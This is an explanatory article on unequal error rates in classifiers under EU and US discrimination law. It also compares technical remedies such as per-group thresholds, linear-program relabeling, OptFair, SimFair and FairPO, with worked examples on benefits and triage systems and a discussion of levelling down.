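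Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage". An organisation can justify the rule or practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Grazioso and colleagues expect most cases about algorithms to involve indirect discrimination, because a classifier usually picks up group differences through other information, such as a postcode, without using race or sex explicitly.

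Using a single threshold for everyone could count as discrimination. Suppose a hospital's triage tool applies the same threshold for "emergency" to all patients and misses many more emergencies in one ethnic group. The hospital might argue that the threshold keeps routine cases from filling up the emergency room. That is a legitimate aim, but if a nurse could catch most of the missed emergencies by briefly reviewing borderline cases, the hospital would struggle to show that its practice was necessary.

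The definition covers disadvantages that a practice *would* cause, so it can apply before any patient is harmed. Grazioso and colleagues point out that an audit can therefore provide relevant evidence before a system goes into use.

A difference in error rates does not by itself prove discrimination. But under Article 8 of the EU's Racial Equality Directive, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not break the law. According to Grazioso and colleagues, a statistical disparity can be such a fact. Shifting the burden of proof matters because the organisation usually knows much more about its classifier than the claimant does.

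The choice of statistic could decide a case. Suppose the patients belong to groups X and Y, and label C means "emergency". The hospital could point out that its tool misses 60% of emergencies in both groups. A claimant from X could reply that the tool misses an emergency in 24% of X's patients, compared with 1.5% of Y's. Both figures are correct, but the hospital's covers only patients who truly have an emergency, so it leaves out the fact that emergencies are more common in X. Whether it is right to leave this out is a legal and moral judgement. Courts decide whether a disadvantage is "particular" and whether the organisation has justified it. Grazioso and colleagues warn that equal statistics neither prove nor rule out discrimination.

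A claimant may also have trouble getting the error rates. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people access to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the explanation must be intelligible and sufficient for the person to contest the decision. But an explanation of one person's result would not normally include the error rates for everyone else.

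### What the AI Act adds

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them. Grazioso and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how to measure bias. It leaves the choice of fairness criteria to developers, standards bodies and, ultimately, the interpretation of discrimination law.

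Article 10 also doesn't specify which labels to check. A developer might compare only overall accuracy between women and men, which would hide the kind of disparity in the city's system. Checking the data is not enough, because even with perfectly representative data, a classifier can miss every case of a rare label if its threshold is too high.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delays them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. The directives on discrimination already apply, so an employer can't defend a discriminatory hiring tool by pointing to the later date.

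### Disparate impact in the United States

US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both in employment. In a disparate-impact case, workers must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative that discriminates less.

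Unequal error rates could matter at each stage of a discrimination claim. Suppose a hiring tool rejects half the qualified women and a tenth of the qualified men. The gap might help establish a disparity, and it would weaken the employer's defence, since rejecting qualified people does nothing for the business. A different tool with similar accuracy and a smaller gap would be evidence that a better alternative exists.

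The Constitution offers less protection against unequal error rates. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not violate equal protection unless the government intended to discriminate. A defendant who challenged a risk score as a denial of equal protection would have to show more than a higher false positive rate for Black people.

### The four-fifths rule

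Software for testing classifiers often includes a "disparate impact" score based on the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, US agencies treat a hiring process as suspect if it selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.4, well below the 0.8 threshold.

The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which groups are selected, regardless of who is qualified. If 50% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, an employer who hires exactly the qualified applicants has a ratio of 0.6 and fails. A tool can also pass while rejecting many qualified members of one group if it accepts enough unqualified members to keep that group's selection rate up.

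Although the rule concerns employment, we can apply the same arithmetic to the city's system to see what happens with several labels.

| Outcome | Group P | Group Q | Q's rate divided by P's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives housing help | 580 of 1,000 | 580 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Receives disability support | 98 of 1,000 | 68 of 1,000 | 0.69 |
| Avoids a fraud check | 956 of 1,000 | 865 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

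Disability support fails the test, but it would pass if the classifier wrongly gave support to another 30 people in Q. The 50 disabled applicants it missed would still have no support. Fraud checks pass because most people in both groups avoid one, even though honest applicants in Q are five times as likely as those in P to be checked. If the auditor compared how many people received a check rather than how many avoided one, the ratio would be 0.33 and the label would fail.

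Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance California published in 1972. They cite an account from the meeting where its drafters chose 80% as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. Proper significance tests were impractical for the staff enforcing the guidance. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 and said it was "not intended as a legal definition" of discrimination. They used it to choose which cases to pursue, at a time when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had as many as 80,000 investigations a year.

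Courts now give more weight to significance tests, and Watkins and Chen cite a recent case in which a federal court held that satisfying the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defence. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the rule flags some practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses others that do. A significance test on selection rates is more reliable with small numbers, but like the four-fifths rule, it doesn't account for who was qualified, so an auditor who wants evidence about errors has to collect it separately.

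### US enforcement since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which revoked earlier presidential actions that supported disparate-impact liability. It directed federal agencies to reduce their enforcement of disparate-impact rules and to remove disparate-impact liability from their regulations.

The order did not change the statutes or the court decisions that interpret them. In late 2026, workers could still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims in housing still applied. But people who can't afford to sue have lost much of the help that federal agencies might have given them.

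The effect is greater under Title VI of the same Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, including many hospitals. Private individuals can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI, so they depended on the federal government to act. A patient whose hospital used a biased X-ray classifier would therefore have little chance of a remedy under Title VI unless they could prove intentional discrimination.

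### Two cases about unequal errors

Most established US tests concern who gets a job, a home or a loan, but a British court and a US regulator have dealt with unequal errors in facial recognition. This software labels a face a "match" if it resembles someone on a watchlist, and a false positive can get an innocent person stopped.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police, which had used facial recognition to scan people in public places. The judges held that the force had breached the equality duty that applies to public bodies in Britain because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though they did not find that it was.

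In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters or troublemakers. The commission alleged that false matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement banning it from using the technology for security for five years. The commission brought the case under consumer protection law, so no court decided whether the unequal errors amounted to racial discrimination.

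## Ways to reduce the disparity and what they cost

A remedy works only if it addresses the cause of the disparity. Lowering the threshold for a rare label can reduce missed cases if its scores are too low, but it can't make a classifier recognise a label that had only twenty training examples. Neither changing thresholds nor retraining will correct records in which doctors overlooked disease. A remedy can also even out errors between labels while making them less even between social groups, or the reverse.

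### One threshold for each label

The remedy that takes the least work is to give each label its own threshold. Developers can do this with the classifier's scores and a sample of correctly labelled cases, without changing the classifier itself. They lower the threshold for a label the classifier often misses and raise it for a label the classifier applies too often.

A multi-class classifier picks the label with the highest score, so it has no separate thresholds to move. Developers can instead divide each label's score by that label's share of the training data before picking the highest, a method called logit adjustment. If the classifier that mistook trucks for automobiles scores a picture 0.60 for "automobile" and 0.30 for "truck", dividing by the training shares of 31% and 7% gives 1.9 and 4.3, so the classifier now labels the picture "truck".

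Zhu and colleagues tried logit adjustment on a photo collection as uneven as the one Terven and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 5% to only 16% on the hardest third of the kinds of object, and fell from 70% to 67% on the easiest third.

These methods even out errors across labels without accounting for groups. The table shows how different thresholds would affect the city's system if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

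| Threshold for "disability support" | Missed in P | Missed in Q | Wrongly given in P | Wrongly given in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Lower for everyone | 5 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Lower for Q only | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 101 of 900 |

Lowering the threshold for everyone gives support to more disabled people in both groups, but also to 144 more people who don't qualify for it. The gap between the groups in the share of disabled applicants who go without support shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17. However, disabled applicants in Q become over four times as likely as those in P to go without support, up from two and a half times.

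### Separate thresholds for each group

Lowering the threshold only for Q equalises the miss rates, so the system satisfies equal opportunity. But it fails equalized odds, because the false positive rate is now 11% in Q and 2% in P.

No pair of thresholds can equalise both error rates between P and Q unless everyone gets the label or nobody does. Each threshold gives a group one combination of false positive and false negative rates, and plotting all the combinations gives the group's error curve. If two groups' curves cross between the ends, the developers can equalise both rates by choosing the threshold in each group that leads to the crossing point. These curves don't cross there because the classifier distinguishes disabled applicants from others better in P than in Q, so it misses fewer of them in P at any false positive rate between the ends.

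The city can avoid this by making the decisions for P partly random. It could lower P's threshold slightly, which would select 86 of the 100 disabled applicants and 31 of the 900 others, and then withdraw support from a random 42% of those selected. That would leave 50 disabled applicants and 18 others with support, the same numbers as in Q under the original threshold. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, get the same effect by adding more random noise to the scores of the group the classifier serves better. They acknowledge that two people with identical applications could then receive different decisions, and suggest tolerating a small gap between groups instead.

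The number of group thresholds also grows quickly. With 14 labels and six groups, developers have to set 84. If they combine two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, they have 40 groups and 560 thresholds, and they would have to estimate many of them from only a few true cases.

The system also has to know each person's group when it makes a decision, and treating people differently on that basis may be unlawful. Xian and Zhao offer a version that estimates the person's group from other information about them. For demographic parity on a yes-or-no label, it averages the groups' thresholds, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group. If the thresholds are 0.5 for P and 0.3 for Q, someone with a 75% chance of belonging to Q gets a threshold of 0.35. The developers still need group data to train the estimator, a poor estimator leaves some of the disparity in place,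 and a hospital using this method would be guessing its patients' race.

### Changing labels after the classifier has chosen them

Sometimes developers buy a classifier that returns only labels, with no scores to adjust. Putzel and Lee designed a method for this case. It uses each person's predicted label, true label and group to produce a table for each group with the probabilities of changing one label to another. For example, if the classifier labels a patient in group Q "urgent", the method might change the label to "emergency" half the time.

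To find these probabilities, the method multiplies each group's table by that group's existing confusion matrix, which gives the confusion matrix after the changes. Each entry in the new matrix is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, and so is the expected number of errors. Minimizing expected errors under a fairness criterion is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The criterion can be equalized odds, equal diagonals, the classwise version or demographic parity.

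Suppose a triage tool recognises 80% of emergencies in P and 60% in Q, and marks the rest "urgent". Changing half of Q's "urgent" labels to "emergency" would raise recognition in Q to 80%. But it would also change half of the correct "urgent" labels in Q, because the linear program cannot identify the wrong ones. The alternative is to downgrade a quarter of P's "emergency" labels, which would reduce recognition in P to 60%. The program compares such options for all labels at once.

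The final labels have to be random. If the system always made the most probable change, it would lose the fairness guarantee and might return the original labels.

Each group's table has one probability for every pair of labels, so five labels and two groups require 50 probabilities. Putzel and Lee tested the method on four datasets under equalized odds. They measured disparity as the average difference between the groups' confusion matrices. When they fitted and tested the method on the same people, the disparity disappeared and accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points. The results were much worse when they fitted it on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest.

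| Dataset | Records | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, on new people | Disparity before | Disparity after, on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 93% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 74% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Weight category | 1,490 | 78% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Fairness improved only on the largest dataset. Putzel and Lee suspect that the weight data were too few or too unevenly spread across the labels. By a rough calculation, though, chance differences between the people used for fitting and those used for testing should lower accuracy by around 10 points. Accuracy fell by 32 points, from 73% on the people used for fitting to 41% on new people, so something else probably contributed.

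Their simulations also show that reducing disparity between groups can lead a classifier to stop using a label. When the program simply minimised the number of errors, it stopped assigning at least one label in 30% of runs. Never assigning a label is an easy way to treat all groups alike on it. When they gave every combination of group and true label equal weight, the program stopped assigning at least one label in only 0.2% of runs.

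### The best possible fair classifier

If accuracy falls after a fairness correction, the criterion may make the loss unavoidable, or the method may be poor. Researchers have recently tried to distinguish these causes by calculating the most accurate classifier that a given criterion allows.

Xian and Zhao prove that, under mild conditions, this classifier starts from the ordinary probability of each label and adds an adjustment that depends on the person's likely group. It then chooses the label with the highest total. A linear program finds the adjustments. Suppose a patient in Q scores 0.50 for "routine", 0.20 for "urgent" and 0.30 for "emergency". If the adjustment for "emergency" in Q is +0.25 and the others are zero, the patient is labelled "emergency" because its total, 0.55, is the highest. Because the method uses scores, it can change borderline cases and leave clear ones alone,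 which the method that uses only predicted labels can't do.

For equalized odds, the groups are combinations such as "belongs to Q and truly has an emergency", so the developers also have to estimate how likely each combination is. The program grows quickly, reaching 3,136 fairness constraints when Xian and Zhao predicted 28 job titles from biographies of women and men. In most of their tests, their method lost less accuracy for a given level of fairness than other corrections made after training. Methods that build fairness into training sometimes reached higher accuracy but usually couldn't make the gaps as small.

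Accuracy fell fastest as the permitted gap approached zero. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, but small samples and errors in estimating people's groups also matter more when the limit is strict. The adjustments depend on the current thresholds, so a lender that later decided to approve more loans would have to recalculate them.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to classifiers whose scores take only a few distinct values, which earlier proofs often excluded. They also add a small reward for spreading probability across labels, which makes the best classifier easier to calculate. Their resulting method, OptFair, has one version that adjusts a finished classifier and another that changes the training. The second version alternates between training the model with a separate penalty for each kind of mistake in each group and raising the penalties wherever the model exceeds the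 permitted gap.

In experiments, OptFair generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods, most clearly when applied during training. Using both versions together rarely helped and usually gave results between those of each version alone. "Optimal" here means making the fewest errors against the recorded labels, and the main tests counted every error equally. An optimal classifier may therefore still be a bad one if the records are biased or if a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm.

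### Training for fairer groups

Changing a classifier's final decisions can't add information it never learned. Developers who control its training can instead change the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

SimFair, whose fairness criterion gives people with similar sets of labels partial weight, adds a penalty to the usual loss. Training minimises

usual loss + λ × (gap between the groups' weighted average scores)

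where λ sets the importance of fairness. Training handles a small batch of people at a time, and a batch may contain nobody with a rare set of labels. An ordinary equal-opportunity penalty then has nothing to measure, whereas SimFair can still use people with similar labels.

Liu and colleagues compared SimFair with the ordinary penalty on census records, using the 18th most common set of labels. The equal-opportunity gap was 0.095 without a penalty, 0.066 with the ordinary penalty, and 0.027 with SimFair at γ = 10. On a rare set of labels in credit-card data, the gap was 0.241 with the ordinary penalty and 0.192 with the best SimFair setting. That test set may have contained as few as ten people with those labels, so the second result is weak evidence either way.

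Improving fairness between groups again worsened performance on labels. As λ increased, F1 fell much more when every label counted equally than when Liu and colleagues pooled the labels, which suggests that accuracy fell most on the rarer labels.

### Training for fairer labels

FairPO and margin regularization try to improve the labels that a classifier handles badly, without using any information about social groups.

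In FairPO, developers choose some "privileged" labels to improve. For each image and privileged label, the method looks for another label that the classifier has misranked against it. If "toaster" is privileged and applies to the image, this could be an incorrect label that scored at least as high. If "toaster" doesn't apply, it could be a correct label that scored no higher than it. The loss pushes the correct label's score above the incorrect one's, and the best-performing version also keeps the usual loss for the privileged label. Non-privileged labels add to the loss only if the model does noticeably worse on them than an ordinary classifier.

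To balance the two sets of labels, the method then gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and increases the weight of whichever set is doing worse relative to its own recent average.

Mondal and colleagues treated the rarest fifth of labels as privileged in two photo collections, COCO and NUS-WIDE. The table shows mean average precision, which measures ranking.

| Training method | COCO, rare labels | COCO, other labels | NUS-WIDE, rare labels | NUS-WIDE, other labels |
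|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.3 | 90.7 | 63.5 | 70.2 |
| More weight on rare labels | 87.3 | 89.9 | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| FairPO (best version) | 89.8 | 90.3 | 67.1 | 69.8 |

FairPO gained more on the rare labels than simple reweighting did and lost less on the others. It also raised accuracy on COCO's rare labels from 94.9% to 98.0%, but the improvement in ranking is better evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise them. The average COCO label applies to under 4% of images, so a classifier that never assigned any of the rare labels would be at least 96% accurate on them.

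Training has to address both kinds of error. In another test, Mondal and colleagues corrected the ranking only in images where a rare label applied. The classifier's mean average precision on COCO fell to 73.2, far below that of ordinary training, because it was no longer trained enough to reject rare labels where they didn't belong.

Margin regularization is for labels that are hard to recognise even with plenty of examples. Because the features of hard classes vary more, Zhu and colleagues require the correct label to win by a larger margin in those classes. They set the margin for class y in proportion to

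(‖μ‖² + ‖s‖²)^(1/3)

where ‖μ‖ is the size of the class's average feature vector and ‖s‖² is the average squared distance of its images from that average. During training they divide the scores by the margin, so a lead that would satisfy the loss in an easy class is too small in a hard one. They also penalise pairs of images from the same class whose features are too far apart.

On a balanced set of photographs in 100 classes, matching the margins to the classes raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.9% on the hardest third and from 84.5% to 85.9% on the easiest third. Giving every class the same margin had almost no effect. The gap between the two groups narrowed only from 28 points to 24, but neither group lost accuracy.

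Neither method necessarily reduces a disparity between groups. Suppose a label has 50 true cases in each of two groups, and the classifier misses 20 in one and 30 in the other. If retraining reduces the misses to 5 and 25, the label's false negative rate falls from 50% to 30%, but the gap between the groups' rates grows from 20 points to 40.

| Method | Tries to even out | When it needs group data |
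|---|---|---|
| One threshold per label | Labels | Never |
| One threshold per label and group | Groups | When setting thresholds and making decisions |
| Linear program (Putzel and Lee) | Groups | When fitting the program and making decisions |
| Adjusted scores (Xian and Zhao) | Groups | When fitting; optional when making decisions |
| OptFair | Groups | When training or fitting |
| SimFair | Groups | When training |
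| FairPO | Labels | Never |
| Margin regularization | Labels | Never |

An auditor still needs group data to find out whether any of them reduced a disparity between groups.

### New labels and new images

All these methods assume that the recorded labels are correct. If doctors overlooked a disease at random in one group, a lower threshold for that group could in principle make up for it, because the scores would still rank patients in the same order. But if developers chose the threshold using the same records, they would count a false positive each time the classifier found an overlooked patient, which would discourage them from lowering the threshold enough.

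Even the best threshold may not help if the doctors' oversights aren't random. They might have missed mainly small lesions in that group, so the classifier learns to score small lesions like healthy tissue. Correcting this requires someone to relabel the images.

Re-annotation is expensive. Checking only the cases where the classifier disagrees with the recorded label saves money and finds random mistakes, but it misses the oversights that the classifier has learned to copy, because its output matches the label in those cases. Re-annotating a random sample from each group would reveal them. Reviewers should not see the original label or, if possible, know the patient's group.

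When the labels are correct but examples are scarce, developers can collect more or generate synthetic ones. An image generator might produce pictures of trucks for a classifier trained on only 90 truck images. It could also produce pictures of boats on land, so that the classifier stops using water to identify boats.

The result depends on the generator's training data. If it learned about trucks from the same 90 photographs, it can recombine what they show but can't reliably supply the kinds of truck they leave out. A generator trained on a much larger collection may add real variety, along with that collection's stereotypes. A medical image generator trained on biased records learns what doctors called pneumonia in each group, so its "healthy" images may contain signs of pneumonia that doctors overlooked. Developers should therefore test the classifier on real images whose labels they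 trust.

Training on altered copies of existing photographs also does little to reduce the disparity between classes. When Zhu and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with two stronger methods of altering its images, accuracy on the hardest third of classes rose from 56.4% to 57.2% with one method and 57.5% with the other. Accuracy on the easiest third rose by almost as much, so the gap between the two groups stayed at about 34 points.

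### When fixing one label worsens another

Labels in the same classifier usually share most of its network, so a change that helps one label can harm another. Blanzeisky and Cunningham studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* using CelebA, which has over 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "Bald" and "Rosy Cheeks". A classifier trained only for accuracy exaggerated differences between the sexes, assigning some labels to fewer women or fewer men than they truly applied to.

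They measured the problem with an index that is zero when the classifier assigns a label to the right number of women and the right number of men. They then adjusted the last layers of the network to improve both the index and accuracy, using a weighted average over all the labels. The index improved greatly for "Big Lips", which had started with one of the worst values, but worsened for "Bald", "Oval Face" and "Gray Hair". They call this the "whack-a-mole" problem. It can happen because the average can improve even when some labels get worse, and each label counts for less in the average as the number of labels grows.

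Giving each label its own final layers largely solved the problem. The labels still shared the earlier part of the network, but Blanzeisky and Cunningham could now adjust one label without changing the others. The index fell across the labels, and accuracy fell by about 5%.

The extra mistakes could be a serious problem for a rare label. If a label applies to 2% of photographs, five extra mistakes per 100 photographs would outnumber the true cases. The index also measures how many people receive a label, not whether they are the right people. A classifier that missed ten bald women and wrongly labeled ten other women bald would get a perfect score for women.

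Separate layers are less help in a multi-class system, where a case that gains one label must lose another.

### Levelling down

Most group criteria require only that error rates be equal, so a system can satisfy them by treating the better-served group worse, which is known as levelling down. In the city's system, randomly withdrawing support achieved equalized odds by denying it to another 30 disabled people in P, without benefiting anyone in Q.

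The city could equalise the errors at Q's lower threshold instead. The classifier would then miss 20 disabled applicants in each group, but to match Q's false positive rate, the city would have to give support to another 83 people in P who don't qualify. This protects disabled people better, but the extra mistakes in P still only make the rates match.

Correcting a classifier that barely works for one group can make it useless. In many of Putzel and Lee's simulations with severe differences between groups and very uneven label frequencies, the corrected classifier either stopped assigning one of the labels or did little better than chance on one of them for every group. Putzel and Lee suggest combining several kinds of remedy in such cases.

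Whether levelling down is ever justified depends on what happens to the benefit that one group loses. If the city has only 150 places on its support programme, a place withdrawn from P can go to someone in Q, and a more equal division may be fairer even if P does worse. But overlooking pneumonia in one patient does nothing for another. Someone might still defend strict parity as a way to press developers to improve the classifier for Q, since P couldn't have the better version until they did. In the meantime, though, patients in P would have more missed diagnoses because of a fault they didn't cause.

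Developers can avoid this by limiting the error rate in each group instead of the gap between groups. A rule that the classifier may miss no more than 20% of disabled applicants in either group would leave P unchanged and require fewer misses in Q. Lowering Q's threshold would meet the rule but add 83 undeserved grants in Q. Better training data for Q might meet it with fewer. The remaining gap in false positives would need a justification, but nobody would lose support merely to close it.

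If a report gives only the gap before and after a correction, readers can't tell real improvement from levelling down. The 30-point gap in missed disability support falls to zero if the miss rate drops by 30 points in Q, but also if it rises by 30 points in P.
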